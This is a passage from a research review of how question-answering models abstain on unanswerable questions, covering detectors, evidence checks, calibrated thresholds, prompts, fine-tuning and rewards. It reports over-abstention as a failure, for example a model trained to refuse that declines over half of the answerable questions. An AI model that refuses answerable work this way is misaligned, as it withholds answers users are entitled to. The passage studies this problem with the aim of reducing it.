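| What came after Early Gothic? | "Norman" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.48 | No |
| What came after Early Gothic? | "Decorated Gothic" | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 | No |

A threshold of zero rejects the invented answer but accepts the wrong extraction, "Norman". Raising the threshold to 1 also rejects the correct answer, while "Norman" still passes. "Norman" has the largest gap because the model would hardly ever give that answer without the passage. The correct answer has a smaller gap because the model partly learned it in training. Bouke found the method weakest on short-answer questions and attributes this to the scoring model's ability to answer from memory.

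A detector of this kind could also flag a correct abstention as unsupported, because the word "unanswerable" isn't copied from the passage. The system can avoid this by exempting such replies.

No study has directly tested the difference between invention and wrong extraction in this setting. *Lookback Lens*, *ReDeEP* and *TPA* all assume that the passage contains relevant and correct information, and Lu and colleagues leave noisy retrieval to future work. The claim that these detectors would miss answers like "Norman" is therefore an inference. Their classifiers combine many heads or sources and might pick up differences that a single measure of reliance does not show. Running the detectors on correct and false answers to SQuAD 2.0 questions, with the false ones sorted into extractions and inventions, would test this inference.

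Some evidence suggests that strong reliance on the input can accompany errors. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) studies models that answer from a network of linked facts, and one warning sign it uses is attention that collapses onto a single shortest path through those facts. The classifier in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* also receives the text that attribution links to each part of a reply, so in principle it could detect that a passage contradicts an answer even when the answer depends heavily on that passage.

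Questions about images provide a clearer example. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) compared a model's attention with records of where people looked when answering the same questions. The average rank correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. In one case, the model attended to the truck it was asked about but called it a pickup instead of a dump truck. "Norman" is a similar error, because it comes from the relevant sentence but is still wrong.

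The attention maps did not help people judge the answers either. Participants predicted whether the model would be right with 57.18% accuracy without the maps and 56.87% with them. The correlations show that a model can attend to the right evidence about equally well whether or not it answers correctly. They cover one way of averaging attention in one image model, so they do not rule out other attribution features.

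### Checking the evidence a model cites

An alternative to using token weights is to have the model cite evidence and a separate model check whether the cited text entails the answer. For the Early Gothic question, the model might answer "Norman" and cite the sentence about Norman architecture. The question and answer together claim that Norman architecture came after Early Gothic, which the sentence contradicts, so the system abstains. The checker can use the word "after" even if the answering model didn't use it. The claim has to include the question, because a checker given only the word "Norman" would find it in the passage.

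*Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) tested how well five models cite evidence on six sets of long documents. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a fine-tuned Flan-T5 generally produced better evidence when they cited passages while answering than when a search tool retrieved evidence afterwards. Citing had almost no effect on the quality of their answers. Two smaller models without fine-tuning cited poorly, and the search tool worked better for them.

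Buchmann and colleagues then ranked answers by whether an entailment model judged the cited text to support them, and measured the area under the curve of answer quality against coverage. On Natural Questions, this ranking improved the area by 4 to 14 points over a random order, depending on the model. On QASPER's questions about scientific papers, the gain was only 2 to 6 points. A random order is easy to beat, and they did not report whether ranking by evidence worked better than ranking by the models' own confidence.

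A passage should not contain good evidence for an answer to an unanswerable question, so the check should filter such answers out. When the system kept only the best-supported answers, the share of unanswerable questions fell on Natural Questions but not on QASPER.

To find out why the check had so little effect on QASPER, the researchers read the 50 GPT-3.5 answers with the weakest support. The answers were often correct, with an average F1 of 66, but in 46 cases the cited evidence was insufficient. Many QASPER answers contain several facts, and the model did not cite the text for every fact. Declining these questions would have removed many useful answers, so a check meant to catch false answers can cause over-abstention when the model cites poorly.

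These results come from older models, and newer ones may cite more completely. A checker can also search for the evidence itself, so that incomplete citations by the answering model don't matter. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares each claim in an answer with overlapping sections of the retrieved text, then with the full text, and returns the evidence for its decision.

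Bouke compared such checks with measures of reliance. On RAGTruth, a fact-checking model that read the whole context and a language model used as a judge were both more accurate than the gap method, and adding the gap did not improve them. The gap method needed about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation, which matters for replies with many sentences. For a single short answer, one check against the passage takes little computation compared with the 2,048 model runs in Ye and Durrett's method.

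A checker can still make mistakes. The entailment models that Buchmann and colleagues chose for QASPER and Natural Questions agreed with human annotators on about 83% of 200 answers from each dataset. A checker also has to read the passage, so it may accept "Norman" by matching topics, as the first model did. Testing it on pairs of questions that differ only in "before" and "after" would show whether it checks the relation.

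## Thresholds, prompts and training that make a model decline

Whether a system scores its answers by confidence, attribution or evidence, developers have to use sample questions to set the threshold at which it abstains. If users then ask different questions about different kinds of text, the same score can correspond to a different chance that the answer is correct.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar questions

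*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) measured this problem with a BERT model trained on SQuAD 1.1. Half of each test came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, such as NewsQA, which uses news articles. All the questions were answerable, so the model had to abstain only when its answer would be wrong.

When the model gave its best span a probability of 0.6, the span was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% on the other datasets. A single threshold therefore let through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. To keep 80% of its answers correct, the system could answer only 48.2% of the test questions.

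Kamath and colleagues added a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. Its seven inputs were the model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Half of its training questions came from SQuAD and half from a third dataset that did not appear in the test. The results are averages over 20 combinations of datasets.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
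|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Highest probability, third dataset added to the model's own training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator helped most when the third dataset resembled the unfamiliar part of the test. Without passage length as an input, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7%, probably because passage length helps identify the dataset.

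The same method hardly worked on questions without an answer. Kamath and colleagues applied the calibrator to 4,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0 and chose the threshold that gave the best score. Exact match was 54.0, compared with 48.9 for a baseline that treats every question alike. A model trained only on answerable questions can assign high confidence to an answer like "Norman" even when no span is right.

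Ye and Durrett later added attributions to the same seven features. Other researchers have combined confidence with a separate estimate of whether the question has an answer.

### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Wagner tested whether a single confidence score can prevent both wrong answers to answerable questions and answers to unanswerable ones. He ran five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on up to 300 SelfAware questions each, half of them unanswerable. The models answered 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly. The three groups to compare were therefore correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and unanswerable questions.

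For each model, Wagner trained simple classifiers on output confidence and on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Wagner measured output confidence by the probabilities of the answer's tokens and the model's uncertainty about the first token. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Information used | Correct versus wrong answers | Answerable versus unanswerable questions |
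|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Output confidence hardly distinguished wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. In Gemma 2 2B, standardised confidence averaged 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. The hidden-state score averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90, so it separated unanswerable questions from the other two groups but hardly separated wrong answers from correct ones. This was not just an effect of the training labels, because the classifier still separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 when Wagner left the wrong answers out of training.

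The hidden-state results on SelfAware look better than they are, because word counts alone reach 0.87 there. Wagner therefore also used 1,000 questions from CREPE, a collection of questions people asked on Reddit. Half of these 1,000 rested on a false premise. Word counts scored only 0.59, output confidence 0.50 to 0.58, and hidden states 0.69 to 0.78. Asking the models directly whether the premise was false scored 0.43 to 0.67.

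With a signal of this quality, strict limits on false answers make models decline many questions they should answer. Wagner set thresholds meant to let models answer no more than 15% of the false-premise questions, and four of the five models passed a statistical check of this limit. On the final test, those four answered only 7% to 9% of the false-premise questions but declined 75% to 91% of the sound ones.

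Wagner then combined the two signals on SelfAware. If s_A is the score for answerability and s_C the confidence in the answer, the system answers only if

s_A ≥ τ_A and s_C ≥ τ_C

A system with this rule could reject the Early Gothic question because of its hidden state, however confident the model was in "Norman".

Each policy had to show, with 90% statistical confidence, that it would answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and let through at most 50% of the model's wrong answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four policies passed:

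| Policy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| Threshold on confidence | 31% |
| Threshold on answerability | 44% |
| Both thresholds | 75% |
| One score learned from both signals | 81% |

These percentages come from only 16 correct answers, of which the two thresholds kept 12 and the confidence threshold kept 5. When Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data, the two-threshold policy passed 68 times and kept 59% of correct answers on average. In the main test it failed on the 2B, 3B and 7B models but passed on the 14B model, where it kept 47%. The detailed results show that a threshold on answerability alone also passed on the 14B model, keeping 35%, although the abstract presents the two-threshold policy as the only one that did.

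None of these questions came with a passage. They were unanswerable because they had no definite answer or rested on a false premise, so we can only infer that two thresholds would help extractive question answering. The inference is reasonable because Kamath and colleagues found that confidence barely detects the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, while Lavi and colleagues detected most of them from hidden states. A direct test would combine Lavi and colleagues' direction with answer confidence on SQuAD 2.0.

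### Practical options

A threshold on hidden states requires access to the model's internals. Other ways to make a model decline have different requirements.

| Option | What a developer needs | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain | Control of the prompt | A few more tokens |
| Confidence threshold | A confidence score and labelled examples | Little, unless the score requires repeated sampling |
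| Hidden-state threshold | Access to hidden states and labelled examples | Very little |
| Separate check of the passage | A second model or a second prompt | Another reading of the passage |
| Fine-tuning to refuse | The ability to train the model, and suitable examples | None |
| Rewards for abstaining | The ability to train the model, and a way to grade its replies | None |

### Instructions to abstain

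Adding an instruction takes the least effort and can have a large effect. Slobodkin and colleagues' hint did, though it somewhat reduced performance on answerable questions. But an instruction can also make a model object more often without making it better at choosing when to.

Wagner asked Llama-3.1-8B 240 CREPE questions, half with a false premise. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a premise. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. In one reply, it wrongly denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic.

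He then used the premise-checking prompt only for the 35% of questions that the hidden-state classifier rated most doubtful. As a control, he used it for a random 35%. The last column follows from the published rates.

| Model and use of the prompt | False premises challenged | Sound premises challenged | Share of challenges aimed at a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, always | 74% | 57% | 56% |
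| Llama-3.1-8B, random 35% | 26% | 20% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, most doubtful 35% | 42% | 14% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, always | 76% | 78% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random 35% | 27% | 27% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, most doubtful 35% | 41% | 16% | 72% |

Wagner writes that this roughly triples the precision of Llama's challenges, but his reported rates imply an increase from 56% to 75%. Only a quarter of the questions in the full CREPE test set have a false premise. With that mix, precision would rise from about 30% to 50%.

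Along with this improvement, the model missed more of the false premises. Its challenges can also contain wrong corrections. When Llama always used the premise-checking prompt, an automatic check confirmed the correction in only 53% of its challenges to false premises.

### Checking whether the passage is enough

The evidence checks described earlier start from a proposed answer, but *Sufficient Context* describes a check that uses only the question and the passage. A passage is sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage is sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

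The researchers labelled 115 questions and passages by hand, many of them with closely related but insufficient text. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, classified 93% correctly. Its precision and recall imply about four errors of each kind, so a system that always followed this check would wrongly decline about 6% of the questions with a sufficient passage and let through about 8% of those without one.

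Without such a check, the models behaved as follows on the same set:

| Model | Wrong answers when the passage was insufficient | Abstentions when the passage was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 27B | 34.6% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 1.6% |

The first column leaves out answers that were correct even though the passage was insufficient, which made up another 8% to 23%. An extractive question answering system should decline to give these answers because the passage doesn't support them, but a general assistant would lose useful answers by declining. On larger datasets, the best models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions with an insufficient passage.

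The researchers therefore combined the check with the model's confidence, using a smaller and less accurate checker to save computation. Compared with confidence alone, this raised accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 10 points for Gemma 27B at low coverage and more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. It made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may gain less.

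Searching again instead of declining can bring in more misleading text. *DeclineCraft*, which uses questions about the game Minecraft, tested a condition in which models could request up to two more searches if they judged the retrieved text insufficient. Average abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while answer accuracy on answerable ones rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching further it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

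### Fine-tuning to refuse

Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse by replacing the answers in some training examples with refusals, and the choice of examples determines what the model learns to refuse. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-tuning, which finds the questions a model gets wrong and changes their training answers to a reply like "I don't know". This teaches the model about the limits of its own knowledge. For extractive question answering, whether a training example gets an answer or a refusal has to depend on the passage rather than on what the model knows.

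Adding refusals to the training data does not always reduce false answers. *Sufficient Context* reports fine-tuning Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples. In one version, 400 examples with an insufficient passage had "I don't know" as the answer.

| Test set and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, no fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| MuSiQue, answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
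| MuSiQue, 20% refusals | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |
| HotpotQA, no fine-tuning | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| HotpotQA, answers only | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| HotpotQA, 20% refusals | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

Training on answers alone eliminated abstention, and adding refusals to the training data restored only a little of it. The test probably understates what refusal training can do, because the researchers saw large differences between saved versions of the model and kept the one with the most correct answers, without giving credit for abstaining. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, gave far fewer false answers after fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0.

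The share of refusals in the training data also matters. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), which describes a question-answering model for banks, varied the share of training examples whose text was insufficient to answer the question from 10% to 30%. A share of 22% gave the best balance. With too few, the model gave more unsupported answers, and above 26% it declined many more questions that it should have answered. The best share may differ for other models and data, since 20% was not enough for Mistral.

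*DeclineCraft* lets readers compare models with and without special training on the same questions. In the table, failures to abstain include both false answers and replies that deny a premise without evidence.

| Model | Failed to abstain on unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking off | 16.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 12.3% | 21.3% |
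| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 26.3% | 4.0% |
| Trust-Align 3B, fine-tuned to refuse | 10.7% | 56.4% |
| Abstain-R1 3B, trained with rewards | 12.3% | 26.9% |

Fine-tuning reduced the failure rate of Trust-Align's base model from 64.3% to 10.7%, but the resulting model declined more than half of the answerable questions. Some of those refusals may have been right, because the search missed the passage with the answer for 9% of the answerable questions, but that is too few to explain most of them.

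The paper concludes that such training moves a model along the existing trade-off between the two errors without improving on it. A low false-answer rate can therefore come mainly from declining more often. The result does not rule out a benefit for small models, because the models that define this trade-off are mostly much larger than 3 billion parameters.

### Rewards that penalise false answers

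In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each reply and becomes more likely to give the kinds of reply that score well. The reward can penalise false answers, like the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, but it also has to discourage the model from abstaining too often.

Suppose that a correct answer or a correct abstention earns 1 point, a false answer loses c points and an over-abstention loses b points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right and u the probability that the passage lacks an answer, the expected rewards are

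answering: p − c(1 − p)

abstaining: u − b(1 − u)

With the values used earlier for SQuAD 2.0, p = 0.45 and u = 0.40, the choice depends on the penalties:

| Penalty for a false answer, c | Penalty for over-abstention, b | Expected reward for answering | Expected reward for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Answer |
| 1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.40 | Abstain |
| 1 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.20 | Answer |

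A developer can therefore use the penalties to choose how cautious the model should be. But the model still needs hard negatives in its training data to learn to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, because the penalties don't provide that information.

In *DeclineCraft*, Abstain-R1, which was trained with rewards, declined far fewer answerable questions than Trust-Align and failed on unanswerable ones at a similar rate. This is weak evidence that training with rewards works better than fine-tuning, because the two models also differ in their training data and Abstain-R1 used a different prompt template from its base model.

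Training may also teach a model to decline only when instructed to. In an experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts omitted this instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The paper recommends keeping the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

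### Intervening while a model reasons

A system can also check for signs of an unanswerable question while a model is working. Liu and colleagues tried this with the reasoning models that often detected an unsolvable mathematics problem but did not abstain. A probe read the hidden states at the end of each segment of reasoning. If it classified the problem as likely to be unanswerable, the system inserted a strict instruction not to guess and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The system also allowed the model to stop reasoning early.

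The five models abstained on 17% to 54% of 284 unanswerable problems before the intervention and on 61% to 78% after it. Accuracy on 284 answerable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 points, so the method can't have caused much harmful over-abstention. The researchers give a full before-and-after breakdown for three of the models.

| Model | Correct abstention | False answer | No conclusion within the length limit | Accuracy on answerable problems |
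|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 27.8% → 15.7% | 55.3% → 23.4% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 25.0% → 14.8% | 53.9% → 11.3% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 16.6% → 12.4% | 36.3% → 12.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |

The instruction was essential, because stopping the reasoning early without it made false answers more common than no intervention did, raising them to between 30% and 35% in these three models. As in Wagner's experiment, the hidden states showed when an instruction was likely to help, and the instruction changed the reply.

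The models were tested on mathematics problems rather than questions about a passage. Most of the increase in abstention came from problems on which they would otherwise have reached no conclusion. This would rarely happen in extractive question answering, because a model that extracts a short answer rarely runs out of space. The fall in false answers, by about a quarter to a half, is therefore a better guide than the increase in abstention to what the method might achieve there.
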